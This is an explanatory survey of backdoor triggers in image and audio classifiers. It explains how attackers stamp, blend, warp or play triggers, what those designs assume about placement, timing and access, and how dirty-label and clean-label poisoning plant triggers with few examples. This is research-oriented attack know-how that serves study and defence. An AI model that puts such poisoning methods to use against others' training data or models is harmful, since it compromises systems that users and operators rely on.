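# Backdoor triggers in image and audio models: their designs and their assumptions about place and time

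## What a backdoor trigger is and what makes it static

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker, a few altered pixels, a tone or a dog's bark. When it is present, the model usually gives a single output that the attacker chose in advance, called the target label. On all other inputs, the model performs about as well as a model without a backdoor.

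The classic image example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a neural network to find American road signs in photographs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The researchers added photographs of stop signs with a small sticker on them to the training data and labelled them "speed limit". The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note at the bottom. Its average accuracy on signs without stickers was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered photographs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

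Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, did much the same to a network that recognises single spoken words. Their trigger was a 21 kHz tone, too high for people to hear. They mixed it into fewer than 1% of the training recordings and relabelled those recordings "off". After training, the tone could make the network classify other words as "off". They also put a poisoned model into an Android application and activated the backdoor by playing the tone from a laptop.

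A sticker or a tone has no special effect on a clean model, so an attacker has to interfere before the model goes into use. The attacker may be someone who contributes training data. Many speech collections come from volunteers online, and Koffas and colleagues assume an attacker who slips a few altered recordings into such a collection without knowing anything about the network. In *FlowMur*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023) assume an even more limited attacker, who can access only recordings of the target word and does not change their labels.

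A hired trainer has far more power. In the arrangement Gu and colleagues describe, a customer sends out a network design and a dataset, gets back the trained weights (the numbers that determine what the network does), and checks the model's accuracy on examples it kept back. If the model passes that check, the customer doesn't notice anything else the trainer did during training.

The attacker may also publish model weights. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) studies an attacker who downloads a general-purpose speech model, adds a backdoor and puts the model back online for others to adapt. This attacker cannot know whether the next user wants transcription or speaker verification, and so cannot choose a target label in advance. The backdoor instead just spoils the output. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan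 and Shmatikov, 2020) considers an attacker who writes training code and may never see the data or the finished model.

### Stamping a trigger onto an image or a recording

To a network, a colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, write the stamping of a trigger onto an image as

x′ = (1 − a)x + at

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger and x′ is the result. The mask a is a grid of the same shape with a number from 0 to 1 in each cell, and the multiplication is cell by cell. Where a is 0, the original pixel stays the same, and where a is 1, the trigger replaces it. Values in between blend the two. For example, if the original value is 100, the trigger value is 255 and a is 0.2, the result is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. The mask's non-zero cells therefore determine where the trigger appears,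 and their values determine how strong it is.

A recording is a sequence of numbers that measure the sound wave at equal intervals. The sampling rate is the number of these measurements, or samples, per second. At 16 kHz, a common rate for speech, one second of audio is 16,000 samples. A recording can hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate, which is 8 kHz in this case, so Koffas and colleagues had to convert their whole dataset to 44.1 kHz before they could mix in a 21 kHz tone.

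For sound, Lan and colleagues write x′ = Add(x, t, τ), with τ for the offset, the distance from the start of the recording to the start of the trigger. (They use a different letter for the trigger.) If the recording has n samples and the trigger l samples, then

x′[i] = x[i] + t[i − τ] for i from τ to τ + l − 1, and x′[i] = x[i] elsewhere.

The offset can be anything from 0 to n − l, where n is the length of the input and l is the length of the trigger, so that the whole trigger fits. An audio trigger mixes with the speech it overlaps and doesn't hide it the way an opaque patch hides pixels.

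Many speech networks receive processed audio instead of raw samples. Software first cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and measures how much energy each frame has at each frequency. Placed side by side, these measurements form a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Often the software then condenses each frame into a short list of numbers, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). Koffas and colleagues use 25-millisecond frames and start a new one every 10 milliseconds, so a one-second recording gives 98 full frames. Lan and colleagues start a new frame every 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds. The network therefore receives something close to an image, in which a later sound appears further along the time axis.

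### Measuring success

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A customer can check it, so an attacker has to keep it high. But the average can hide a larger drop in one class. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the sticker, average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns the target label. Li and colleagues define it as a probability, conditional on the true label not being the target. Inputs from the target class are excluded because classifying them correctly would count as a success even without a backdoor. Papers often shorten the term to ASR, which in speech research also stands for automatic speech recognition.

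Not everyone excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. The formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes them, and Koffas and colleagues computed their rate on the entire test set. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a backdoor that works on half of the inputs from the other nine. Li's definition gives a success rate of 50%, and the looser one gives about 55%. A model with no backdoor scores near 0% under Li's definition and about 10% under the looser one. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) reports 10% for face-recognition models trained on ten people without any trigger. The two rates are close when an attack nearly always succeeds, but they differ noticeably when a trigger mostly fails, which is the case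 of interest once triggers start to move.

### Appearance and location

Li and colleagues call a trigger static if it has the same appearance and location in training and in use. They define location as the bottom-right pixel of the smallest box that encloses the trigger, and appearance as the colours and arrangement of the trigger's pixels inside that box. In the stamping formula, a and t never change for a static trigger. For a sound, the appearance is the waveform, including its pitch, length and loudness, and the location is the offset. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same two properties, and its example is a white square that is always in the top-left corner.

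A trigger can have a fixed pattern without a fixed position. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) uses recorded clicks of pens, keyboards and computer mice, each 220 milliseconds long, at random positions in the speech. *BadNets* includes triggers with and without a fixed position. In its experiments on handwritten digits, the trigger is a bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom-right corner of every image, which is static in the strict sense. The sticker on the stop sign is not, because Gu and colleagues placed and scaled it relative to the sign, and signs appear at different positions and sizes in photographs.

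The usual opposite of "static" is "dynamic", but papers use that word in different ways. Lan and colleagues use it for triggers that can sound at any moment, Salem and colleagues for triggers whose pattern and location both vary, and Abbasi and colleagues for triggers that a program computes anew for each input. "Position-independent" is a clearer term for a trigger meant to work at any place or time.

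Li and colleagues ran their tests with a 3 by 3 patch in the bottom-right corner of a 32 by 32 image. Counting from zero, the patch covers rows 29 to 31 and columns 29 to 31, so the mask is 1 at those nine pixels and 0 at the other 1,015. A patch of this size could sit in 30 × 30 = 900 positions, but the poisoned training images show it in only one. To activate the backdoor, the attacker has to place the same nine colours, in the same arrangement, at the same rows and columns of the image that reaches the network, which may differ from the image the camera took. If software first shrinks a 320 by 320 photograph to 32 by 32, the patch on the photograph has to be 30 by 30 pixels and flush with the corner. If software trims the edges, the patch may be lost.

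An audio trigger might be a 0.1-second sound that starts 0.05 seconds into a one-second clip sampled at 16 kHz. It occupies 1,600 samples, from sample 800 to sample 2,399, which is one of 14,401 possible positions. With 25-millisecond frames every 10 milliseconds, twelve of the 98 frames contain some of the sound and eight lie wholly inside it. To use the trigger, the attacker has to reproduce the same 1,600 values at the same loudness, starting 800 samples into the clip, regardless of when the spoken word starts. A 10-millisecond delay moves the pattern by exactly one frame. A 5-millisecond delay also changes where the frames cut the sound, so the values in each frame change slightly.

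### What a design presumes about place, time and access

An attacker who edits the audio file can place the trigger at sample 800 every time. To do the same with a loudspeaker, the attacker would need to know when the device starts recording and allow for the sound's travel time, which is about 47 samples per metre at 16 kHz. Because the same trigger can require such different access, it helps to name a design's assumptions separately. A placement assumption is about where in the image the trigger will appear, a timing assumption is about when in the recording it will sound, and an access assumption is about how much control the attacker has over the input, from editing the file to merely being in the same room.

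Wenger and colleagues point out that most earlier work on images inserted the trigger digitally, which assumes that the attacker can access the image-processing software while it is running. They call this a "rather strong assumption". A person who wears a scarf or sunglasses as the trigger does not need that access. For audio, Yun and colleagues assume that the attacker can only play a sound that the microphone picks up together with the speech. The attacker does not know what the speaker will say and cannot choose when the trigger starts relative to the speech, so it has to work at a random offset. Yun and colleagues call such a trigger "sync-free". Some designs don't require the attacker to do anything when the model is in use. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of a car in a rare colour, which can occur in an unmodified photograph.

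Poor access tends to rule out exact timing, but a trigger that needs no exact timing can still require good access. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) distinguishes signals that an attacker embeds in the waveform from triggers that are natural properties of the speech. An electric-guitar effect applied to a whole recording, one of the designs that Lan and colleagues review, involves no timing assumption because it has no offset. However, the attacker must have the recording in hand to apply it, which Lan and colleagues regard as a severe limit on practical use.

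Attackers sometimes cannot control a trigger's timing during training either. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* places its clicks at random positions because an outsider who contributes audio does not control how the trainer will slice it.

### Position effect and position mismatch

Experiments on trigger position measure two different things, which papers often confuse. Let s(p, q) be the attack success rate when the trigger is at position p in training and position q in use. A position effect is a difference in s(p, p) between positions, which occurs because the network learns the trigger better in some places than in others. Position mismatch means that q differs from p, and the resulting drop in success rate is s(p, p) − s(p, q).

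In 2021 Koffas and colleagues put their tone at the beginning, middle or end of the clip and tested each model with the tone in the same position as in its training data. They found a position effect: with their smaller network, short tones worked worst in the middle, which they connect with the speech that the tone overlaps there. *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling* (Koffas, Picek and Conti, 2022) used the same three positions but let the training and test positions differ, so it measured mismatch. Li and colleagues also measured mismatch, by keeping the patch in its corner during training and moving it only in the test images. Success fell steeply within a few pixels. Wenger and colleagues found that earrings make a poor trigger for face recognition and attribute this to their place at the edge of the face. This is a position effect, because earrings hang from the ears in both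 training and use.

A good result on one question implies nothing about the other. A network trained four times, each time with the patch in a different corner, could learn the patch perfectly every time and still fail to respond when it appears in another corner. "Works in any position" may therefore mean that the attacker can choose any position before training, or that the attacker can change it afterwards. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, list position as a parameter of image triggers, along with size, colour and poisoning rate (the share of training examples that carry the trigger). "Position" here could have either meaning. So could "position sensitivity", the name that *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives to a test with the trigger in each corner, in the centre and at random. The paper concludes that the attack is "resilient to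 variations in both trigger size and position". That conclusion covers a misplaced sticker only if the training position stayed fixed while the test position changed.

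## Image triggers and where each must appear

Some image triggers are small patches that have to appear at particular pixels. Others cover the whole image, but their details still have to fall at the same coordinates as in training. The full-image design therefore relies on nothing shifting, cropping or flipping the image between the attacker's edit and the network.

### Patches in a fixed place

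Gu and colleagues make the strictest placement assumption in their experiments on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They put their trigger, a bright pixel or pattern, in the bottom-right corner after checking that this corner is dark in every clean image, so that no ordinary digit could activate the backdoor by accident. They then trained a network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. With the single-pixel trigger, at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to receive the target label, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

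A single bright pixel has almost no distinctive appearance, and in the middle of the image it could be part of a pen stroke, so the network has to recognise it mainly by its position. The stop-sign sticker is assumed to have a set position on the sign rather than in the photograph. Gu and colleagues placed it using each sign's position and size, which they took from a box in the dataset's labels. They had no data on the sign's angle, so they could not tilt the sticker to match. The network proposes regions of the photograph that may contain a sign, then converts each region to a grid of fixed size before classifying it. The sticker therefore lands in roughly the same part of that grid wherever the sign is in the photograph.

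The two networks also seemed to detect their triggers differently. In the digit network, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. They found none in the sign network, and suspect this is partly because the signs and their stickers appear at many scales and angles.

Later patch designs mostly kept the trigger in a corner. Abad and colleagues tabulated the settings of 19 attack papers. Six of the 19 entries give a location, and all six include a corner. Two list only the bottom right and one lists only "corners". The other three add the centre, the middle of the top and bottom edges, or random locations. Many of the 13 entries without a location are for patterns that cover the whole image. Abad and colleagues chose papers that resemble three well-known attacks, so the table isn't a random sample, but it suggests that people who use patches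 usually put them in a fixed corner.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, kept the fixed region but let the network determine the colours inside it. Their attacker has a finished model and none of its training data. The attacker first draws a mask M, which is 1 inside the trigger's region and 0 outside, in any shape. Next comes the choice of one or more neurons, the internal units of the network, that are easy to excite. The researchers pick the neuron whose incoming weights have the largest total size. The region starts with random colours, and an optimisation then adjusts them to minimise

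cost = (v₁ − f₁(x))² + (v₂ − f₂(x))² + …

Here fᵢ(x) is the value of neuron i when the network receives x, and vᵢ is the high value that the attacker wants. Each step multiplies the direction that lowers the loss by M, then moves x slightly in the resulting direction, so pixels outside the region never change. Finally, the attacker retrains the later layers to connect the excited neurons to the target label.

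In a face-recognition network, this procedure raised the activation of one well-connected neuron from 0 to 107, and the resulting trigger worked on 91.6% of the original face images. When the procedure targeted a randomly chosen neuron instead, the activation stayed at 0 and the trigger worked on 47.4% of the images.

Because M enters every step, the colours are suited to one region of the input. Each neuron in the early layers receives only a small part of the image, so the same patch elsewhere would feed different neurons. The researchers also compared trigger shapes. On the original images, an Apple logo succeeded 95.5% of the time and a square 86.8%, but a watermark spread across the whole image succeeded only 59.1% of the time. They attribute the difference to pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small area, so scattered pixels are less likely to get through.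 On faces from outside the original data, all three shapes succeeded every time, so spreading the trigger out reduced success only on images that the network already classified confidently.

The same method also worked when the trigger had no fixed place in the frame, as with a billboard that grows and moves across the view as a car approaches. In a driving simulator, Liu and colleagues put the trigger on billboards at several points along the road and retrained the network to steer slightly right when one was in sight. The steering error was 0.018 on ordinary scenes and 0.393 with the billboard in view.

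### Patterns that cover the whole frame

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a complete second picture into each image:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

A blended trigger uses the stamping formula with a picture k as the trigger and the same mask value α in every cell. Choices of k have included a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise with an independent value for every pixel. The attacker can blend k faintly into the training images, so that an inspector is less likely to notice it, and more strongly into images used after training, because success rises with α. In a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000 images, 115 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 80%.

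Those faces came from YouTube videos, and the dataset's creators had already aligned them, so the eyes and mouth sat at about the same coordinates in every image. The attacker added the overlay to these aligned images. Chen and colleagues concede that changing every pixel "may not be feasible for real-world attacks, especially at test time", which led them to try worn accessories such as glasses. They also tested one whole photograph of a face as a trigger. They modelled the slight differences in how cameras would record that face as random noise of up to 5 brightness levels per pixel, without shifting the face within the image.

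Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added stripes to traffic signs:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

The trigger adds a striped pattern v to the image x, giving x′ = x + v. At row i and column j, v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m), where m is the image width in pixels, f is the number of cycles across the image and Δ is the strength. With Δ = 20, each pixel becomes up to 20 levels brighter or darker on a scale of 0 to 255. Because v doesn't depend on i, the stripes are vertical, and moving them up or down changes nothing.

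A small sideways shift can nearly invert the stripes. Barni and colleagues used 6 cycles on images 32 pixels wide, so the wavelength is 32/6 ≈ 5.33 pixels, and a shift of half that, about 2.7 pixels, puts every bright stripe where a dark one was. For a sideways shift of d pixels, the correlation between the old and new stripes is cos(2πfd/m), where f is the number of cycles and m is the image width in pixels. A correlation of 1 means the same pattern, 0 means no relation and −1 means the exact negative. The correlation is 0.38 after a shift of one pixel, −0.71 after two and −0.92 after three. It returns to 0.92 at five pixels, nearly a full wavelength, and to 1 at 16 pixels, exactly three wavelengths.

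Some whole-image patterns tolerate small shifts better. For handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues used a ramp that brightens gradually from left to right, v(i, j) = jΔ/m. They chose it because the digits stand on a nearly uniform dark background, where a network can detect a gradual change. The ramp would be hard to detect in the busy texture of a road sign. With Δ = 30 and m = 28, moving it by one pixel changes each value by only 30/28, or about 1.1 levels. By contrast, neighbouring pixels in Chen's random noise are unrelated, so a one-pixel shift leaves a correlation of about 0 with the original pattern once the average brightness is subtracted. The cartoon has broad patches of colour, so it would still mostly overlap itself after such a shift. All of these patterns cover the same area, but how much misalignment each can tolerate depends on the size of its finest important detail.

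This arithmetic describes only the input, and the network's response depends on what it learned. A network that had learned to detect the stripes' spacing would still respond to inverted stripes, but one that had learned to detect brightness at column 1 and darkness at column 4 would not. Barni and colleagues also trained with standard augmentation, which randomly alters training images to add variety. If the alterations included shifts, the network was trained on stripes in several alignments. The inversion at 2.7 pixels is a reason to expect the trigger to work less well when shifted, but only a test with displaced stripes could confirm this.

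### Reflections and warps

Photographs taken through glass often contain a faint second scene. A different group, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, used that effect as a trigger:

x′ = x + x_R ⊗ k

Here x_R is another photograph, ⊗ is convolution (each pixel of the result is a weighted sum of nearby pixels), and k now stands for the weights. The researchers modelled three kinds of reflection. In the first, the reflected scene is as sharp as the main one, and k is a brightness factor between 0.05 and 0.4. In the second, the reflection is out of focus, and k is a blur. In the third, thick glass produces a double image, and k adds two copies of the photograph, shifted apart by a random distance between 3 and 8.

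The reflection attack drew its triggers from a set of photographs. The attackers started with 5,000 candidates from a public image collection, repeatedly trained test models, scored each photograph by how many images it pushed into the target class, and kept the best 200. Both the poisoned training images and the test images received random photographs from this set, with a randomly chosen kind of reflection.

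On German traffic signs, reflection triggers reached a success rate of 91.7%, against 73.3% for stripes and 24.1% for a BadNets patch. The patch result is far below what Gu and colleagues reported, apparently because the comparison poisoned only images that already belonged to the target class, unlike the original BadNets attack. When the attack used only one kind of reflection, success ranged from 87.3% for sharp reflections to 90.5% for blurred ones.

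A reflection trigger does not have to appear at a particular spot in the frame. A network that responds to reflections of 200 different photographs, some blurred and some doubled, is unlikely to depend on a certain colour at a certain pixel. The doubled reflections include a small displacement, but only between two copies of the same scene. The trigger is less specific, however, because real windows also produce reflections.

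Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, add nothing to the image and instead bend it slightly:

x′ = W(x, M)

M is a warping field. For each pixel of the new image, it gives the displacement to the point in the original from which W takes the colour. If that point lies between pixels, W blends the nearest ones. For example, a displacement of half a pixel to the right gives the average of a pixel and its right-hand neighbour.

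Nguyen and Tran make the field by drawing random displacements at a 4 by 4 grid of control points, scaling them to an average size of half a pixel, and interpolating smoothly to fill in the rest. They then clip the field so that no pixel takes its colour from outside the image. They make the field once and use it to warp every triggered image, both in training and in use. The choice of random field hardly matters, since eight networks, each with its own field, averaged a 99.4% success rate on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes.

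At first the networks learned pixel-level traces of the warping process instead of the bend itself. Nguyen and Tran therefore supplemented the clean and triggered training examples with a third kind, warped with a randomly disturbed field but correctly labeled. The finished CIFAR-10 network gave the target label to 99.6% of properly warped images and classified 93.6% of the wrongly warped ones correctly, so the backdoor depends on a specific field. This result does not measure tolerance to a shift, because the wrong warps added random jitter at every pixel instead of moving the whole field slightly to one side.

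Three facts suggest that WaNet tolerates some misalignment. On a 32-pixel image the control points are about ten pixels apart, so the warping field is nearly the same one pixel away. Training also included random cropping and rotation, as well as random mirroring on CIFAR-10. Finally, Nguyen and Tran used a phone to photograph 50 triggered images on a screen, and the network gave 96% of the photographs the target label. Such photographs are never perfectly aligned with the original files, but the test was small and nobody measured the misalignment.

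Nguyen and Tran rejected simpler distortions, such as a shift, stretch or rotation. Moving a camera produces the same changes in ordinary photographs, so clean images could look identical to triggered ones.

### Where "static" ends

Some attacks compute a new trigger for every image. Abad and colleagues describe one called SSBA, in which a neural network encodes a short text chosen by the attacker as faint changes to the image. Abbasi and colleagues describe a similar design, the Input-Aware Dynamic attack, in which a generator network produces a trigger for each image that works only on that image.

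In the stamping formula, the fixed trigger t becomes t(x), a function of the image. An attacker can't print t(x) on a sticker or copy it from one picture to another, so it makes little sense to ask where it must appear. The attack instead assumes that the attacker has the image file and can run the generator on it.

The designs above differ in how close they come to this boundary. Stripes add exactly the same numbers to every image, so they are static in the strictest sense. A warp applies the same field each time, but the resulting changes depend on the picture, and an evenly blue sky doesn't change at all. Reflections are added by a fixed procedure whose inputs vary. Labels in the literature don't reliably match these differences. The table by Abad and colleagues marks the stripes and WaNet as "dynamic" and the reflections as "static", roughly the reverse of what the definition by Li and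 colleagues implies.

### A separate place for each target label

*SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses dependence on location, a drawback for most attackers, to fit many backdoors into one model. Each target label gets its own square block of the image and one colour channel (red, green or blue), and the attacker selects the label by choosing where to put the trigger.

SFIBA places its triggers in blocks at strictly fixed locations, but their appearance varies. On CIFAR-10 the blocks are 8 by 8 pixels, each in the top-left quarter of an otherwise unused 16 by 16 square. A 32 by 32 image holds four such squares, so with three colour channels there are twelve places for ten classes. For 256 by 256 images, blocks of 12 by 12 pixels give 300 places. The trigger is a faint change in texture, which the attacker makes by mixing in some frequency content from another image. Its strength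 varies from image to image to keep it invisible.

The average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.7%. An older attack, One-to-N, selects the label by the strength of a patch rather than its position. In the same tests, it averaged 60.8% on CIFAR-10 and 14.0% on traffic signs.

Neighbouring blocks in SFIBA alternate between horizontal and vertical textures, so the network can use texture as well as location to tell the triggers apart. When Yin and colleagues stopped requiring the textures to alternate, success stayed between 97.4% and 99.6% for every class, so location and colour were enough. This result does not show that an ordinary corner patch depends on its corner, because training on SFIBA's examples rewards the network for telling blocks apart, and training on a single patch that always sits in one corner does not.

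Yin and colleagues also prove that if an invisible trigger moves to a region that does not overlap its old one, the network assigns the target label a probability below 0.5. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, a theory that replaces a very wide network with a simpler model. They conclude that the moved trigger fails, but this follows only when there are two classes, because with ten classes a label with a probability of 0.4 can still be the most probable.

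The empty margins are meant to stop augmentation, which moves the blocks during training, from pushing one label's trigger into another's place. On CIFAR-10, the blocks occupy columns 0 to 7 and 16 to 23, and a left-right flip moves them to columns 24 to 31 and 8 to 15, which are all empty. Success was 99.7% with augmentation in training and 99.8% without it, so moving the blocks had little effect. These figures don't cover an attacker's errors in placing the trigger. A large enough error could select the wrong label instead of none.

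### Shifts, crops, flips and resizing

Software often changes an image before it reaches the network. In the earlier example of a 3 by 3 patch in the bottom-right corner of a 32 by 32 image, trimming two pixels from every side removes eight of the patch's nine pixels. A left-right flip moves the patch to the bottom-left corner, but if the patch is repeated in all four corners, all four are still occupied after the flip.

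Whole-image patterns lose less to trimming, but enlarging the trimmed image distorts them. If the software cuts the same two pixels from each side and stretches the other 28 columns back to 32, only 5.25 of the six stripe cycles are left and the wavelength grows from 5.3 to 6.1 pixels. A left-right flip turns the stripes into their negative moved sideways by one pixel, which has a correlation of −0.38 with the original. Plain resizing keeps all six cycles, but it does more damage to random noise because shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens the noise.

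The four middle columns of the table below describe what happens to the trigger in the image, which follows from how the trigger is constructed. Only the last column contains measured results.

| Design | Small shift | Crop | Left-right flip | Resize | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | Covers different pixels | Partly or wholly lost | Moves to the opposite corner | Scales with the image | Li and colleagues: success falls steeply within a few pixels |
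| Optimised patch | Feeds different neurons | Lost if near the edge | Region and colours mirrored | Scales with the image | Billboards at several roadside points raised steering error from 0.018 to 0.393 |
| Blended overlay | Noise misaligns; broad shapes mostly overlap | Edges lost; the rest misaligns if enlarged | Pattern mirrored | Broad shapes survive; shrinking weakens noise | Above 80% on aligned faces |
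| Stripes, 6 cycles in 32 pixels | Inverted at 2.7 pixels sideways; no change vertically | 5.25 cycles remain of 6 after a 2-pixel trim | Correlation of −0.38 | Still 6 cycles | 73.3% on traffic signs, in the *Reflection Backdoor* comparison |
| Reflections | Little change | Most of the reflection remains | Reflected scene mirrored | Scales with the image | 91.7% with random choices from 200 photographs |
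| Warp | Field nearly the same | Field stretched if the rest is enlarged | Sideways displacements reversed | Scales with the image | 96% of 50 images photographed from a screen |
| One block per label | Partly leaves its block | Outer blocks damaged | Lands in the empty margins (CIFAR-10) | Scales with the image | 99.7% after training with augmentation |

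## How poisoned training data plants a trigger

An attacker plants a trigger by changing some training examples, and ordinary training then makes the network respond to that trigger. The number of examples needed depends on whether their labels look wrong, how the training software alters the images, and whether the trigger stays in one place.

### Dirty-label poisoning

Gu and colleagues used dirty-label poisoning in both their digit and stop-sign experiments. The attacker picks some images from outside the target class, stamps the trigger on them, changes their labels to the target label and adds them to the training set. Someone then trains the network as usual.

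Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the labels. With the common cross-entropy loss, the loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and 0.99 gives 0.01. On a poisoned set of n examples, training minimises

(1/n) [ Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + Σ ℓ(f_θ(x′), y_t) ]

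Here ℓ is the loss and f_θ is the network. The first sum covers the clean images x with their labels y, and the second covers the triggered images x′ with the target label y_t. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) calls these two parts the clean task and the backdoor task. The training software minimises their total.

The second sum can have very few terms. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) reproduced the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and found that 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the 50,000 training images, were enough. Li, Koren and colleagues tested six attacks on the same dataset, and four succeeded almost every time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

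Some papers calculate the poisoning rate differently. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) defines it as the share of the target class that the attacker replaces, and calls the share of the whole training set the "effective poisoning rate". With ten equally large classes, replacing 6% of one class poisons 0.6% of the training set.

### Why the network learns the trigger quickly

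In a dataset with ten equal classes, about 10% of the clean images have the target label, but all of the triggered images do. The trigger also looks much the same every time, so a network can learn it from a few pixels, but the network needs many examples to learn what a bird looks like because birds differ in colour, pose and background.

The poisoned examples also reinforce one another. Each training example contributes a gradient, the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce its loss. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, found that gradients from poisoned examples agreed with one another much more than those from clean examples, especially early in training. They attribute this agreement to the shared target label. The poisoned gradients were also larger.

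Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. In every case, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs.

Wu and colleagues found an exception. They saw the same rapid learning with blended overlays and stripes, but their network learned a small BadNets patch more slowly than the clean images, although the attack eventually succeeded. They suspect that data augmentation was damaging the patch. Li, Koren and colleagues avoided this problem in the nine-attack experiment by turning augmentation off, on the grounds that it hinders backdoors.

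### Clean-label poisoning

A picture of a cat labelled "bird" looks wrong to anyone who checks it. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to search a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. Of the roughly 300 images with the highest loss, about 20 were poisoned. A random sample of 300 would contain 0.6 poisoned images on average.

Clean-label poisoning alters only images that already belong to the target class. If the target label is "bird", the attacker stamps the trigger on images of birds and doesn't change their labels. On its own, this works badly. Even when Tsipras and colleagues stamped 25% of the target class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

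Stamping the trigger only on images with the target label is not enough to plant it. If the target label is "bird" and the stamped images show birds, the network can already recognise them, so the trigger adds little. With cross-entropy loss, a training example pushes up the score of its own label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that label. For a stamped bird with p = 0.99, the push is 0.01. For a stamped cat labelled "bird" with p = 0.01, the push is 0.99, or 99 times as large.

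Tsipras and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise before stamping them. The first of their two methods uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. The attacker finds the list that best reproduces an image of the target class and the list that best reproduces an image of another class, then generates a new image from the point a fifth of the way from the first list to the second. The new image still looks like the target class but has lost some of its distinguishing features.

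The second method makes small changes to the pixels that mislead a separate, already trained classifier:

x_adv = the image x′ that maximises ℓ(f(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the separate classifier, y is the correct label and ε limits the total change. The researchers chose ε = 300, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so this allows a typical change of about 300/√3,072 ≈ 5.4 levels out of 255 per value. All the altered images they inspected still matched their labels. The attacker then stamps the trigger on x_adv and keeps the label y.

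With 75 such images, the second method succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes, while plain stamping was ineffective with fewer than 300. Larger changes to the images made the attack stronger but the labels less believable. Clean accuracy stayed the same unless the attacker poisoned the whole target class, and then the network misclassified every trigger-free image of that class.

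The training losses support this explanation. Tsipras and colleagues poisoned 300 car images and tracked the network's loss on them. With the trigger, the loss was similar to that on clean images, and often much lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout training, so the network was classifying these cars mainly by the trigger.

Adding a little random noise to the images strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that a network trained on featureless images learns to use the trigger only when nothing else is visible, so it later responds to a clear picture of a cat rather than to the trigger on it. They offer the same explanation for the weaker results of the GAN method, whose images tend to be blurry.

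Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) independently reproduced the pixel-based attack in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, using 500 poisoned images and a patch in the bottom-right corner. The attack succeeded in 86% of trials. They also found that all four poisoning attacks they studied became less effective with a tighter limit on pixel changes, and much less effective when training included flips and crops.

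### What the attacker controls

The attackers in these experiments supply data, but others control less or much more.

| Attacker | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Labels | Images and training |
| Clean-label contributor | Pixels of some images | Augmentation and training |
| Dirty-label contributor | Pixels and labels of some examples | Augmentation and training |
| Hired trainer | Data, augmentation, loss and weights | The customer's checks |
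| Publisher of weights | Everything about the original training | The next user's data and training |

An annotator can plant a backdoor by corrupting only the labels of clean images. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes such an attack. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a patch in each corner, that never appears in the victim's training data. They first train their own backdoored model, then choose labels that lead the victim's training along a similar path.

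An attacker hired to train a model can stamp the trigger on the images after the software has cropped and flipped them, so it always lands exactly where intended. According to Wu and colleagues, attackers who control training can also learn the trigger and the weights together, as some audio attacks do, or train a generator to make a new trigger for each image.

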